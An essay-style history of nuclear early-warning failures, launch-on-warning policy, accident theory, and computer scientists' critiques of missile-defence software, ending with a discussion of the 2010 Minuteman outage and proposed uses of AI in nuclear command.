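Schelling had argued that missiles able to survive an attack would remove the reason to fire first. John Steinbruner, a political scientist at the Brookings Institution, pointed out in a 1981 article, "Nuclear Decapitation", that such missiles were not enough if the commanders could not survive. He estimated that fewer than 100 Soviet weapons, and perhaps as few as 50, could leave the American forces without coherent direction. This was less than 2 per cent of the Soviet strategic arsenal. Some crews might still retaliate on their own, but nobody could coordinate them or tell them to stop.

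A leader who thinks war has become unavoidable then has two reasons to hurry. An early strike might destroy the enemy's command system, and an early order will get through before the enemy destroys the leader's own. Steinbruner therefore considered the weakness of the command system more dangerous than the weakness of the missile silos, which Washington was debating at the time.

Blair was a Minuteman launch officer from 1972 to 1974 and recalled practising launch on warning about a hundred times. In his books *Strategic Command and Control* (1985) and *The Logic of Accidental Nuclear War* (1993), he argued that both countries came to depend on launch on warning because their command systems were vulnerable, whatever their stated policy. A president might formally be free to wait, but officers had built their plans and training around a quick launch, and the forces would be much less effective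 after an attack.

American officials had argued since the 1950s about whether to launch missiles on warning of an attack. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2019) show that in 1959 the scientist Jerome Wiesner told President Eisenhower that infrared sensors could give enough warning to fire missiles before the enemy destroyed them. The following year, National Security Council staff doubted that a warning system's report should be grounds for firing weapons that could not be recalled. When an Air Force general used launch on warning to justify a new satellite, Robert McNamara was reportedly "furious" and replied that the United States would never do it while he was Secretary of Defense.

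The best argument for launch on warning was deterrence. Harold Brown thought in 1970 that the possibility of a quick launch would make an attack on the Minuteman fields risky and unattractive, because the Soviet missiles might hit empty silos. Later, as Secretary of Defense, he supported adding the option to the war plan. The Joint Chiefs called it "launch under attack" but defined it the same way as launch on warning, as a launch before the first warhead arrived. Soviet planners used a similar term for a launch after the first explosions, while the attack was still under way.

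Odom wanted to cancel the option in 1979. He did not think the sensors could reliably show that the missile fields were under attack. The American missiles would hit empty Soviet silos, and their explosions might destroy American warheads arriving later. Paul Nitze, a veteran defence official, called launch on warning "inexcusably dangerous" in a time of intense crisis.

Time was also very short. A 1975 RAND report estimated that Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after a presidential decision. If satellites gave 27 minutes' warning of a land-based attack, 20 minutes remained to detect it, telephone the president, decide and send the order. If there were only seven minutes' warning of a submarine missile attack, no time remained for these steps.

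In a 1981 directive, President Reagan said that the United States should not rely irrevocably on launch on warning, but should leave Soviet planners very uncertain about what it would do. This uncertainty may have deterred a deliberate attack, but it also gave Soviet planners a reason to prepare for an American launch caused by a false alert. The dispute over launch on warning continued through the 1980s and led to a lawsuit.

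### The same alarm in calm and in crisis

Petrov was right to consider the political situation, because the meaning of an alarm depends on how likely an attack was before it sounded. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, makes this precise:

odds of attack after the alarm = odds before × (chance of the alarm if there is an attack ÷ chance of the alarm if there is none).

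Suppose a warning system detects 99 per cent of real attacks and gives a serious false alarm on one peaceful day in 1,000. The fraction in brackets is 0.99 ÷ 0.001, or 990. The table uses this figure for three situations. The last column adds a second, independent sensor of the same quality, which should also detect any attack but reports nothing.

| Situation | Chance of attack that day, before the alarm | After the alarm | After the second sensor reports nothing |
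|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| Crisis | 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 1% |
| Grave crisis | 1 in 100 | 91% | 9% |

An officer who dismisses the alarm in calm times will be right 999 times out of 1,000, but one who dismisses it for the same reasons in the grave crisis will usually be wrong, even though the equipment and its error rate are the same. This adds to the danger of Bracken's spiral, because every alert on one side moves the other side down the table, toward the grave crisis.

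Petrov's point about the five missiles also fits the formula. If only one real attack in 100 would begin with only five missiles, the fraction falls from 990 to about 10, and even in the crisis the alarm raises the chance of attack only to about 1 per cent. A decapitating strike might begin with a few missiles, but they would probably not come from Montana, because missiles launched there took half an hour to arrive.

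The numbers are invented, and nobody knows the true chance of an attack on any day. The false alarm rate may also rise in a crisis, as it did in October 1962, when the military hurried unfamiliar radars into service. If false alarms become ten times as common, the chance that an alarm in the crisis signals a real attack falls from 50 per cent to 9 per cent. Officers should therefore trust the equipment less when they are most frightened, which is hard to do.

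### Complex systems and normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that better staff or equipment could prevent all serious failures. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he began with the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in 1979. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that it had been signalled to close, so the operators believed it was shut and reduced the emergency cooling. Each fault was small, and nobody had foreseen the combination.

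Perrow argued that such accidents are bound to happen in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot easily see. In a tightly coupled system, trouble spreads before anyone can work out what is wrong. A university is complex, but its departments are loosely connected, so one department's mistake does little harm to another. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A nuclear power station has both properties, and Perrow called its accidents "normal" because they follow from the design, though they may be rare.

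He also thought that no organisation could manage both properties well. Unexpected faults require people on the spot to use their own judgement, but tight coupling leaves no time for discussion and so requires strict procedures and instant obedience. The Pentagon duty officer who declined to follow the rules during the rocket debris alert of October 1979 was right, but an organisation that depends on quick reactions cannot let every officer do the same.

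Perrow classed military early warning as a complex and tightly coupled system. But in a short discussion of NORAD's false alerts, he thought it very unlikely that one could start a war by itself, because the sensors were independent and several people had to make deliberate decisions before anyone could launch. The system was tightly coupled as far as the officers' displays, but the officers provided some slack. Perrow still wanted the world to give up nuclear weapons and nuclear power because he thought the risks outweighed any benefit.

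### Sagan's search for near misses

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, tested Perrow's theory in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) against the view of researchers who thought some organisations handled dangerous technology with remarkable safety. These researchers gave four main reasons: leaders who put safety first, backups for people and equipment, constant training with authority for those on the spot, and learning from mistakes. The American nuclear forces seemed to be a good example, with strict discipline, plenty of money and no accidental war or nuclear explosion. Serious trouble even there would be strong evidence for Perrow's theory.

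He found a great deal, especially during the Cuban missile crisis. In a summary of his cases, the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2018) describes how a bear climbed the fence of a military base on 25 October 1962. The intruder alarm there set off the wrong alarm at another base, and pilots prepared to take off in nuclear-armed interceptors. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing his car's lights.

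Two days later an American U-2 reconnaissance aircraft strayed over Siberia because of a navigation error, and Soviet fighters took off to intercept it. The American fighters that went to protect it carried only nuclear weapons, because their ordinary missiles had been replaced as a routine precaution during the alert. The error and the precaution were each manageable alone, but together they created the possibility of an air battle with nuclear weapons.

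People also bypassed rules under pressure. The first Minuteman missiles were unfinished when the crisis began, and Air Force officers at Malmstrom got them ready by makeshift methods that let a single launch centre fire them, although the design required two centres to agree. At Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, staff launched a long-planned test missile on 26 October while other missiles there were receiving nuclear warheads. Soviet intelligence might have found it hard to tell the test from the start of an attack.

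Sagan's most original point is that a backup, which usually makes a system more reliable, also adds something that can fail and makes the system harder to understand. The B-52 that crashed near Thule in 1968 was there to back up the radar station's links, but a detonation of its own nuclear weapons could have produced the signals of a Soviet attack.

Extra warning sensors create another problem. Suppose three sensors err independently, and each misses one attack in 100 and gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000.

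| Rule for declaring an attack | Attacks missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor only | 1 in 100 | One every 2.7 years |
| Any one of three | 1 in 1,000,000 | About one a year |
| At least two of three | 1 in 3,400 | One every 900 years |

If any one sensor can start an alert, adding sensors makes false alarms more frequent. Requiring two to agree may solve both problems, but only if their errors are independent, as the figure of 900 years assumes. If one faulty computer can corrupt all three reports once in ten years, the system will give a false alarm about that often. The staff may also trust the system too much, as SAC trusted its duplicate lines in 1961.

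Sagan also found that organisations learned poorly from their mistakes. Officers had reasons to hide errors or blame a junior colleague, and secrecy kept one unit from hearing about another's. Podvig makes the same point about Soviet secrecy. Sometimes the organisation fixed the latest fault but not the underlying problem. Forden notes that seven months after the 1979 alert, NORAD had another with a completely different cause.

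### The reply from high-reliability researchers

Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, of the University of California at Berkeley, had studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power station. Carriers land aircraft on a crowded, moving deck, often at night and with crews whose average age is about 20, yet serious accidents are rare. The researchers found that, under pressure, experienced people took charge of what they knew best, whatever their rank. Even a junior sailor could stop a landing. Crews practised constantly and treated small errors as warnings.

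The carrier crews used both strict central rules and local judgement, switching between them as the work became busier. This challenges Perrow's claim that an organisation cannot combine the two.

La Porte replied to Sagan in "A Strawman Speaks Up", part of a 1994 journal symposium. He said the Berkeley group had described how a few unusual organisations worked and had never claimed that good organisation could make accidents impossible. He thought the two approaches answered different questions, one about why accidents happen in some systems and the other about how people in others avoid most of them. Perrow sided with Sagan and doubted that aircraft carriers were as complex and tightly coupled as the systems that worried him.

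La Porte was right that a list of near misses is evidence only against a claim that nobody made. But his evidence from aircraft carriers is hard to apply to nuclear warning. A carrier crew lands aircraft every day and immediately finds out whether it did so safely. Warning crews held thousands of conferences about harmless events, but they had no experience of a real attack and very little of a false alert during a crisis. They could become excellent at recognising a satellite fault in peacetime without learning how they would behave with both countries' forces on full alert.

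### What the absence of war proves

The simplest objection to Bracken, Blair and Sagan is that no alert led to war. People stopped every false alarm, including several in years of high tension, and for decades both countries kept thousands of weapons ready without firing one by mistake.

How much this proves depends on how many comparable cases there were. If each case has the same chance *p* of leading to war, the chance of getting through *n* cases without one is (1 − *p*)^*n*, as with Russell's monthly risk. The table gives the highest *p* that still leaves a 5 per cent chance of avoiding war in all *n* cases.

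| Cases without war | Highest risk per case that the record leaves plausible |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 3,850 | 0.08% |

The last row is roughly the number of missile display conferences that American officers held in 1979 and the first half of 1980. That is good evidence that routine false alarms in peacetime were very unlikely to cause a war. The first row is the number of times the United States put its nuclear forces on worldwide alert. Three cases are too few to show that such alerts were safe or that they were very dangerous, since a risk of one in 1,000 would fit the record just as well.

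How each mistake was stopped matters more than how many there were. Officers dismissed the NORAD alerts because independent sensors showed no missiles, and this check would probably work again as long as the sensors survived. Podvig thinks it helped that Soviet officers were slow to believe their unreliable equipment and expected a nuclear war to follow a long crisis. That expectation helped Petrov, but in a long crisis it would have made a false alarm more believable. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, NORAD could only wait to see whether a missile hit Florida, and one man reached the runway in time to stop nuclear-armed interceptors.

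## Computer scientists on automatic launch and missile defence, 1969 to 1988

In most of the false alerts up to 1983, officers had a few minutes to compare data from different sources. A system that shoots down missiles in flight has less time, so its software must make most of the decisions. In 1969 the computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider, who had directed the Defense Department's computing research, doubted that anyone could trust such software before it had been used against a real attack.

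President Nixon had just proposed Safeguard, a system of radars and nuclear-armed interceptors to protect American missile silos. In a book of essays on the plan, Licklider argued that large programs usually took longer and cost more than expected, and that all of them contained errors. People found those errors through daily use, but Safeguard's software would not do its real job until a nuclear attack. The Army opened its only Safeguard site, in North Dakota, in 1975 and closed it within months, so nobody found out whether the software would have worked in an attack.

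### Programs that nobody understands

Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist, was known for ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he warned that many large programs had grown beyond anyone's understanding. Teams had written them over years, later programmers had patched them, and the original programmers had left. Wiener had feared that people would understand a fast machine too late to stop it. Weizenbaum thought people might never understand these programs, and that nobody would then feel responsible for what the programs did.

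He also described how the Pentagon had set up its computers to turn true reports of the secret bombing of Cambodia into false ones, which officials then read as fact.

Nobody fully understands a general's mind either, but a general can give reasons when a colleague asks and may notice that a situation is new. A program of the 1970s did these things only if its programmers had provided for them.

### Borning's argument

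Alan Borning, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, worked with Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR). The group grew out of discussions at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto in 1981. One of its founders, Severo Ornstein, had helped build the first ARPANET nodes.

In *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War*, Borning (1987) agreed with most reviewers that the NORAD alerts of 1979 and 1980 had not come close to starting a war. He asked whether either superpower could responsibly adopt weapons and policies that assumed its computers would not fail. He argued that there was too much doubt about the computers to rely on them, but did not try to prove that they would fail.

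Much of the doubt came from conditions that nobody could test. Engineers trust a complex system after it has worked for a long time in real use. Nuclear command systems had worked for years in peacetime, but never with both sides on high alert at once. The physical effects of a nuclear war could not be rehearsed either. In 1962, the electromagnetic pulse from a test explosion over the Pacific put out streetlights in Hawaii, 800 miles away. Later electronics were much more sensitive, but after a 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, engineers could study the effect only with simulators and underground explosions.

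A program's record without failures has to be long to prove much, as does a record of false alarms that led to no war. Engineers need about 3,000 realistic trials in a row without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that a program fails less than once in 1,000 uses, and they had no realistic trials of a nuclear war.

Borning considered faulty specifications a harder problem. A specification describes what a program should do, and its writers have to foresee every situation the program will meet. At Thule in 1960, nobody had thought about the moon. The Gemini V spacecraft came down 100 miles from its target because a programmer had ignored the Earth's motion around the sun. In 1979 the authorities shut down five nuclear reactors after finding an error in a program that predicted how well they would survive earthquakes. The program should have ignored the signs of the numbers it added, but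 it let positive and negative numbers cancel. Values of 5 and −5, for example, would have totalled 0 instead of 10.

A mathematical "proof of correctness" shows only that a program matches its specification, so a program proved correct could still have mistaken the moon for missiles at Thule. Borning suggested the more modest name "proof of relative consistency".

Backups had limits too. The first space shuttle had four computers running the same software and a fifth running a different program. Its launch was delayed at the last minute because the computers were out of step, a fault that a single computer could not have had. An earlier correction had created a 1 in 67 chance of this mismatch whenever the crew switched the system on. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama in 1975, a single fire in a cable tray disabled many safety systems that were supposed to back each other up.

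Borning cites an estimate that 20 to 50 per cent of corrections to a program introduce a new error. At those rates, removing 100 errors takes about 125 to 200 corrections, because the new errors must be corrected too.

A long program has the same weakness as the long chain of equipment in the prototype WWMCCS network. Edmund Berkeley edited the magazine *Computers and People* (1985), which had published a shorter version of Borning's argument. He calculated that if each of 10,000 steps has a 99.99 per cent chance of going right, the chance that they all do is about 1 in 3. A system that can recover from a wrong step will do better.

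Borning accepted that NORAD could improve greatly by using ordinary modern methods, such as checks for corrupted messages. But he concluded that the main danger was a combination of an international crisis, alerts on both sides and a human or machine error. He thought technical improvements could not remove this danger, so the solution had to be political. One way to depend less on software was to allow more time before responding. Borning mentioned Blair's proposal that the United States wait 24 hours after an attack before any nuclear retaliation, if its command system could be made to survive that long.

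His argument cannot be used to estimate how likely a disaster was, and it applies to people as well as computers, since no president had ever faced a real attack either. The physicist Ashton Carter (1985) made a similar point in *Scientific American*, writing that some uncertainty about nuclear war would always remain, however good the equipment and training. This supports Borning's practical advice to avoid plans that work only if everything goes as intended.

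### Launch on warning in court

The physicist Richard Garwin had proposed such a plan in case American submarines ever became vulnerable. If satellites detected a massive Soviet attack, the United States would immediately launch about 50 Minuteman missiles, unarmed, and a coded signal would arm them in flight. Officials would decide the response in advance, so the president would only have to judge whether a massive attack was under way.

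Garwin calculated that random noise would almost never imitate the code. Even with 1,000 stray signals a minute, the risk would shorten the average human life by less than a tenth of a second. Earnest's group had made the same kind of calculation for BOMARC, with a much worse result.

Borning thought Garwin's figure was correct but misleading, because it covered only one kind of failure. Garwin's plan relied on satellites alone, without the usual confirmation by radar. The Soviet Union would see 50 missiles coming without knowing they were unarmed, and might fire back.

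Clifford Johnson, a computer manager at Stanford University, sued the Secretary of Defense, claiming that the United States was already operating a launch-on-warning capability. He argued that this took away Congress's power to declare war and handed the president's powers to subordinates, because the president would have no time to decide. Johnson publicised the case in August 1985 on an early internet forum about computer failures, RISKS Forum (1985), under the title "Can a Computer Declare War?"

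Public testimony gave Johnson some support. General Ellis of SAC had told Congress that launch on warning was an option the United States had and must keep. Blair went further, testifying that US forces were "operationally geared" for it. But neither statement showed that a computer could order a launch, and the formal procedure still required the president's decision. Johnson argued more convincingly that a president who had only a few minutes, a computer's evidence and a fixed list of options might not really be making a decision.

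The courts never examined that point. They dismissed the case, and a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal in 1988. American judges generally leave disputes over military strategy to Congress and the president under the political question doctrine.

### *WarGames*

In the film *WarGames* (1983), officials discover in an exercise that many missile crews will not turn their launch keys, so they replace the crews with a computer. A teenager looking for new video games connects to the computer by telephone and unknowingly starts a war simulation. *Nuclear War and Computer Generated Nuclear Alerts* describes the scene in which he tells the officer in charge that the missiles on the screens are not real, and the officer has five minutes to decide whether to believe him or the equipment. The computer then tries to launch real missiles, and stops only after it has played through every possible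 war and found no winner.

The computer's control of the missiles was unrealistic, but the false attack on the screens was plausible, since NORAD had displayed a simulated attack in 1979.

The break-in was the part of the film that influenced policy. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan's book *Dark Territory* (2016), President Reagan watched the film in June 1983 and asked General John Vessey, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether anything like it could happen. Vessey reported a week later that the problem was much worse than the president thought. In September 1984 Reagan signed a directive, NSDD-145, that gave the National Security Agency a leading role in protecting sensitive government computers. Many in Congress disliked giving an intelligence agency so much influence over civilian systems, and the Computer Security Act of 1987 made the National Bureau of Standards responsible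 for protecting most of those systems.

### Why Parnas resigned

In March 1983 Reagan called on scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The resulting research programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), was meant to destroy missiles at every stage of flight, partly with weapons in orbit. An early official study estimated that the software would need 6 to 10 million lines of code. The best time to hit a missile was in its first few minutes, before it released its warheads and decoys, so people would have almost no time to decide anything.

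In May 1985 the programme's managers invited David Parnas, a leading expert on software design, to join a panel on computing. Parnas (1988) recalled in *SDI* that the panel paid $1,000 a day. He resigned on 28 June. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits 'Star Wars' Panel*, he was the first scientist hired by the SDI office who was known to have quit. He had advised the Navy for years and worked on software for military aircraft, and he did not oppose military work in general.

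*Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) contains the eight short essays that Parnas had sent with his resignation. He began by explaining how software differs from older kinds of engineering. If an engineer makes a bridge beam slightly thinner, the bridge becomes slightly weaker, so engineers can learn a great deal about the cases in between from a few tests. A program has a huge number of separate states, and changing one bit can change its behaviour completely, so testers may learn nothing about one case from testing another.

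Programmers cope by trial and error, releasing a program once they are finding new errors slowly enough and fixing the rest while it is in use. Parnas had seen debugging notes on the walls of trucks that carried military computers in Vietnam. SDI's software would have to work the first time, because the war would be over before anyone could repair it.

The missile defence system would also face an enemy trying to defeat it. Programmers would have to make assumptions about Soviet missiles and decoys that the Soviet Union could change on the day of the attack. They could not predict which of their own sensors, computers and lines would still be working. Existing methods for tolerating failures worked only if failures were rare, independent of each other and familiar from past experience, and Parnas expected none of these conditions to hold in a nuclear war.

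Better methods would help, but not enough. Since 1977 Parnas had led a Navy project to rewrite one aircraft program using the best available techniques. The Navy had expected it to take two to four years, but it was still going on. The techniques reduced errors without eliminating them. They worked best for programmers who had built similar systems, and nobody had built anything like SDI.

The programs Parnas had seen proved correct were each under 500 lines long. In 2009, researchers in Australia proved that a much longer program, the roughly 8,700-line core of an operating system, met its specification. But his other objection, that nobody could write a trustworthy specification for SDI, did not depend on the length of the program.

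### The Eastport group's answer

The rest of the panel carried on as the Eastport Study Group, with the computer scientist Danny Cohen as chairman. Its *Summer Study 1985* (1985) accepted much of what Parnas had said. The group expected the software to contain errors, saw no way to test it fully short of war, and did not think that artificial intelligence or program proofs would be sufficient. But it blamed the proposed designs. Contractors had planned the weapons first and treated the software as an accessory costing less than 5 per cent of the total. They had also assumed that every part would share one up-to-date record of all the targets.

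The group thought a missile defence could manage without such a record, which makes sense for a bank because losing a single transaction spoils the accounts. It proposed a hierarchy like an army's, in which small "battle groups" of satellites tracked and attacked the missiles near them and sent only summaries upwards. Details from the other side of the world are of no immediate use in operating a weapon with a range of 2,000 kilometres. Neighbouring satellites might exchange data every hundredth of a second, while the central command would need an updated summary only about once a second.

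The obvious drawback is that two satellites may fire at the same missile while another gets away. In the group's preliminary simulations, satellites that chose targets from their own sensor data needed only about 20 per cent more shots than a perfectly coordinated system. The group thought this was acceptable, because extra weapons cost only money, while software that was too complex might never work "at any cost".

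The main benefit was in testing. If each battle group could fight independently, engineers could test one and infer how all would perform. The United States already judged its nuclear missiles this way. If a missile hit its target in 16 out of 20 tests, planners expected about 80 per cent of the force to do so, because one missile's failure does not usually cause another's. The group admitted that some useful coordination would remain, such as deciding which warheads to attack in mid-flight so that too many did not fall on one area. This would be difficult to test directly, so engineers would have to rely on simulations.

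The group wanted the central command to keep control over whether the satellites could fire, even in a decentralised system. It suggested that the command might arm only some of them, to match the size of an attack.

### The debate at MIT

CPSR's Boston chapter brought the two sides together at MIT in the autumn of 1985. Parnas and Weizenbaum spoke against the software, and Cohen and his fellow panel member Charles Seitz spoke for it. *"Star Wars" Revisited* (Bowyer, 2002), an article for teachers of computing ethics, uses a video of the event. Some of the audience laughed when the moderator, Michael Dertouzos, explained that planners wanted a "consistent distributed database" of missile tracks. They laughed because it is very hard to keep scattered computers in exact agreement during a battle.

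Parnas argued that nobody could know the system would work when needed, even with the ordinary confidence a driver has that the car will start. According to Bowyer's summary in *Video Review*, Weizenbaum said that it was impossible to write software for a system whose specifications nobody could know in advance. Seitz replied that the choice of design mattered more than programming technique, and described the group's hierarchy. Cohen cited the space shuttle as proof that large, complex software could work. Parnas answered that NASA could postpone a launch at the last second, but the president could not ask the Soviet Union to postpone a war.

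Bowyer compares SDI with other complex systems in a table, part of which appears here.

| System | Must respond immediately | Faces an opponent trying to fool it | Opponent controls the starting conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess program | No | Yes | No |
| Telephone exchange | Yes | No | No |
| Space shuttle | Yes | No | No |
| Fighter aircraft | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| SDI | Yes | Yes | Yes |

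Bowyer thinks that Parnas was essentially right and that Seitz did not refute him. He simplifies the exchange to Parnas saying "We can't test it" and Seitz replying "We can build it". This is a little unfair to Seitz, because the Eastport design was partly an answer to the testing problem. The two sides really disagreed about whether testing the parts could show how the whole system would perform against an enemy.

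Suppose 1,000 interceptors each have an 80 per cent chance of hitting a target in tests. If their failures are independent, about 800 will hit in a war, and the total will almost never fall below 750. Now suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the enemy has a new decoy that fools every interceptor. The average falls only to 720, but one time in ten the defence fails completely. Tests against familiar decoys would give the same 80 per cent in both cases.

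The Eastport group hoped to reduce this risk by buying different hardware and software from different companies. But all the companies would work from the same intelligence about Soviet weapons. Borning, who sided with Parnas, added that the battle groups would still affect each other. They would have to exchange data to tell warheads from decoys, and one group's explosions would create noise in another's sensors.

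Parnas also held the software to a higher standard than the Eastport group did. He judged it by Reagan's aim of making nuclear weapons obsolete, which required near certainty that it would work. The Eastport group wanted a defence good enough that Soviet planners could not count on a successful attack, and did not expect early versions to be nearly perfect. Even an unreliable defence might create that doubt, because the attacker cannot test it either. Parnas's argument is therefore very strong against Reagan's aim but weaker against this smaller one. Even if the smaller aim had been met, the United States would still have relied on nuclear deterrence for many years.

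The argument continued beyond MIT. In December Parnas told a congressional committee that the software would be vulnerable to "catastrophic failure" (Gordon, *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan*, *New York Times*, 1985). The same month, Lin (1985) concluded in *The Development of Software for Ballistic-Missile Defense* that reliable software for such a defence might be impossible. Cohen and Seitz complained in *Star Wars Software* that Lin and Parnas were answering their own concerns and not the Eastport report. Eight computer scientists at Berkeley said in the *Statement on Star Wars* (Thompson, Lawler and colleagues, 1985) that they would refuse to take part in the programme.

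### Strategic Computing

DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, began a separate programme called Strategic Computing in 1983 and planned to spend $600 million on it over five years. The agency aimed to use artificial intelligence in a robot vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a battle management system that would suggest courses of action to commanders and send out their orders.

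The Defense Science Board's *Military Applications of New-Generation Computing Technologies* (1984) supported DARPA's three projects, arguing that they would force researchers to solve practical problems. The board's task force, led by the biologist Joshua Lederberg, was most hopeful about expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human experts. It thought these could help in seven areas, including missile defence, war simulation and logistics.

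The task force acknowledged that a laboratory demonstration might need 100 rules and could take a day to answer, but a system for life-or-death decisions would need 10,000 rules and have to answer within a second. Collecting the rules might cost more than everything else combined. Its members disagreed about how soon any of this would work and published their views in signed appendices.

Critics thought that adding rules would not make such systems safe. Parnas found that experts' rules were often inconsistent or incomplete, and that programmers added a new one whenever the system failed, until nobody could predict what it would do. Borning pointed out that a battle management system would give useful advice only in situations its experts had foreseen, and would not usually warn anyone when it had passed its limits. Jonathan Jacky, who wrote a critical chapter on the programme for a 1987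 book, also objected to its effect on universities. In *Against artificial intelligence in weapons* (2023), he recalls how DARPA changed from a generous sponsor of general research into a more political one with military aims.

These were good objections to the expert systems of the 1980s, which could use only the rules that people had written for them. The objections do not apply in the same form to later systems that learn from examples, although those systems can also fail in situations unlike those examples.

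### What became of the programmes

SDI never produced the defence Reagan had described. In 1990 its managers adopted Brilliant Pebbles, a plan to put thousands of small interceptors in orbit, each able to find and attack a missile largely on its own. This was close to the Eastport group's idea. The Clinton administration cancelled the plan in 1993 and turned to smaller, mainly ground-based defences. Because nobody had built the system, neither side of the MIT debate could claim that experience had proved it right.

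The argument about testing returned in 2001, when Secretary of Defense Donald Rumsfeld said that the United States would probably deploy some missile defences before it had finished testing them. He gave a blunter version of the Eastport group's smaller aim, arguing that even a system that did not work properly would make an adversary think twice.

Strategic Computing's robot vehicle could drive itself slowly along roads, but DARPA dropped it in the late 1980s, and the pilot's assistant did not enter regular service. The most useful military result of this line of research was DART, a planning program that helped American staff schedule the movement of troops and supplies during the Gulf crisis of 1990 and 1991. Planners could check its schedules before acting on them and correct its mistakes the next day.

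## Nuclear command networks and artificial intelligence since 1991

On 23 October 2010, an American missile squadron in Wyoming lost normal contact with all 50 of its Minuteman III missiles for about 45 minutes because one launch control centre transmitted out of turn. Armed forces have since begun to consider using artificial intelligence (AI), which is more complex than the equipment involved in that incident, for nuclear warning and command. Both raise the concern of whether the people in charge can still notice and stop a mistake when part of the network malfunctions.

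### Fifty missiles out of contact

The squadron had five underground launch control centres, each normally responsible for ten missiles. The centres took turns on a shared network, constantly sending queries to check the missiles' condition. *No Significant Threat From Missile Glitch, Officials Say* (Cronk, 2010) quotes an Air Force spokesman who said that one centre "didn't wait to take its turn" and transmitted in the wrong time slot. Air & Space Forces Magazine compares the result to 50 people trying to talk at once on the same walkie-talkie frequency.

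The crews restored contact by isolating the faulty centre, and for a while controlled all 50 missiles from a single centre. According to *US Investigates Nuclear Missile Incident* (Pessin, 2010), investigators suspected a circuit board, and the same type of part had failed at two other missile bases in the late 1990s. The lines were intact in 2010, but the faulty centre kept transmitting and blocked the others, much as faulty hardware in one part of the ARPANET had disrupted the whole network in 1980. SAC's loss of its lines in 1961, by contrast, was caused by the failure of a relay point.

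The squadron held one-ninth of the country's land-based nuclear missiles. Officials said a backup airborne launch control centre could have fired them. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon cites hardware glitch in ICBM outage* (2010) reports that officials had not activated it because the country was not on high alert.

Bruce Blair, the former launch officer, pointed out that this backup protected only the ability to fire. He argued in Time's *Could Terrorists Launch America's Nuclear Missiles?* that during the outage the crews could not detect and cancel an unauthorised launch order. According to Blair, a missile that receives such an order waits about 30 minutes so that the crews can cancel it, and the outage lasted longer than that. A rogue crew might have sent an order just before contact failed, or an intruder might have broken into the radio receivers that connect the missiles to the aircraft.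 Security teams can insert pins that stop a missile from launching, but they needed several hours just to inspect all 50 sites.

Blair called this a remote, worst-case scenario. Officials insisted that an accidental launch had been impossible. A valid order needs secret codes, so the jammed messages could not have fired a missile the way electrical noise raised two BOMARCs in Florida in 1959. However, an outage and a false order may be connected, because an intruder planning to send the order would have a reason to cause the outage first, although investigators found no sign of an intruder.

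The crews in Wyoming knew something was wrong because they received error messages, but a program that analyses warning data can give a wrong answer while all the equipment appears to be working.

### What AI might do, and what officials rule out

Most of the AI under discussion is machine learning, in which a program learns patterns from examples instead of following rules people wrote. Language models are one type of machine learning program. They learn from huge amounts of text and write text in reply.

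| Task | What AI could do | Position in the United States in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor analysis | Tell missiles from sunlight, debris and other false signals | Warning systems are partly automated; more AI is under discussion |
| Protecting the network | Spot intruders and unusual traffic | Work has begun |
| Intelligence and planning | Summarise reports and suggest options | In use for conventional operations, including the war with Iran |
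| Communications | Find routes around damaged or jammed links | Proposed |
| Deciding to use nuclear weapons | Order or trigger a launch | Ruled out by official policy |

The United States is modernising its nuclear command network. Agahi (2026) explains in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that AI could change how computers process and check warning data and present it to officers. Progress seems slow. The analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp said in War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that nuclear uses of AI were "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to intelligence analysis, planning and office work.

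Those other uses may still affect nuclear decisions, because the same commanders and advisers read the results. Kenneth Payne, a strategy scholar at King's College London, told Axios that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos" (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026). But he expected language models to play a growing part in advising the people who control the missiles.

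### More time, or less

Better detection is a good reason to use AI in warning. The moon and sunlight on clouds caused the false alarms of 1960 and 1983, and a program trained on enough examples might recognise both at once. It could also compare data from every sensor in seconds. If it assessed a warning in one minute instead of the four that officers take, a president with 20 minutes to respond to an attack by land-based missiles would gain three minutes. Communications that kept working under attack would also give leaders less reason to fire early, as Baran had argued.

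The first difficulty is that a program has no recorded nuclear missile attacks to learn from. It can learn what a missile looks like from the thousands of real launches that satellites have recorded, but developers would have to simulate an attack, and a simulation contains only what its makers thought of. Wiener had the same worry about machines that learned from war games.

Even a very accurate program would make mistakes if it judged enough events. A program that correctly dismissed 99.9 per cent of the roughly 3,850 events behind the missile display conferences of 1979 and early 1980 would have mistaken about four of them for attacks. Tests on the same records could not show how often it would miss a real attack, because the records include no real attacks.

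Governments might also use the time saved to act faster instead of thinking longer. Nathan Orlando, a political scientist at Benedictine College, warns that new missiles could cut decision time to as little as three minutes. According to RTVI's *Американский Think Tank*, a Russian summary of his article, this pressure has led some experts to propose an automatic retaliation system, a modern version of the Soviet Perimeter. Orlando objects that deterrence has depended on people having time to communicate and reconsider.

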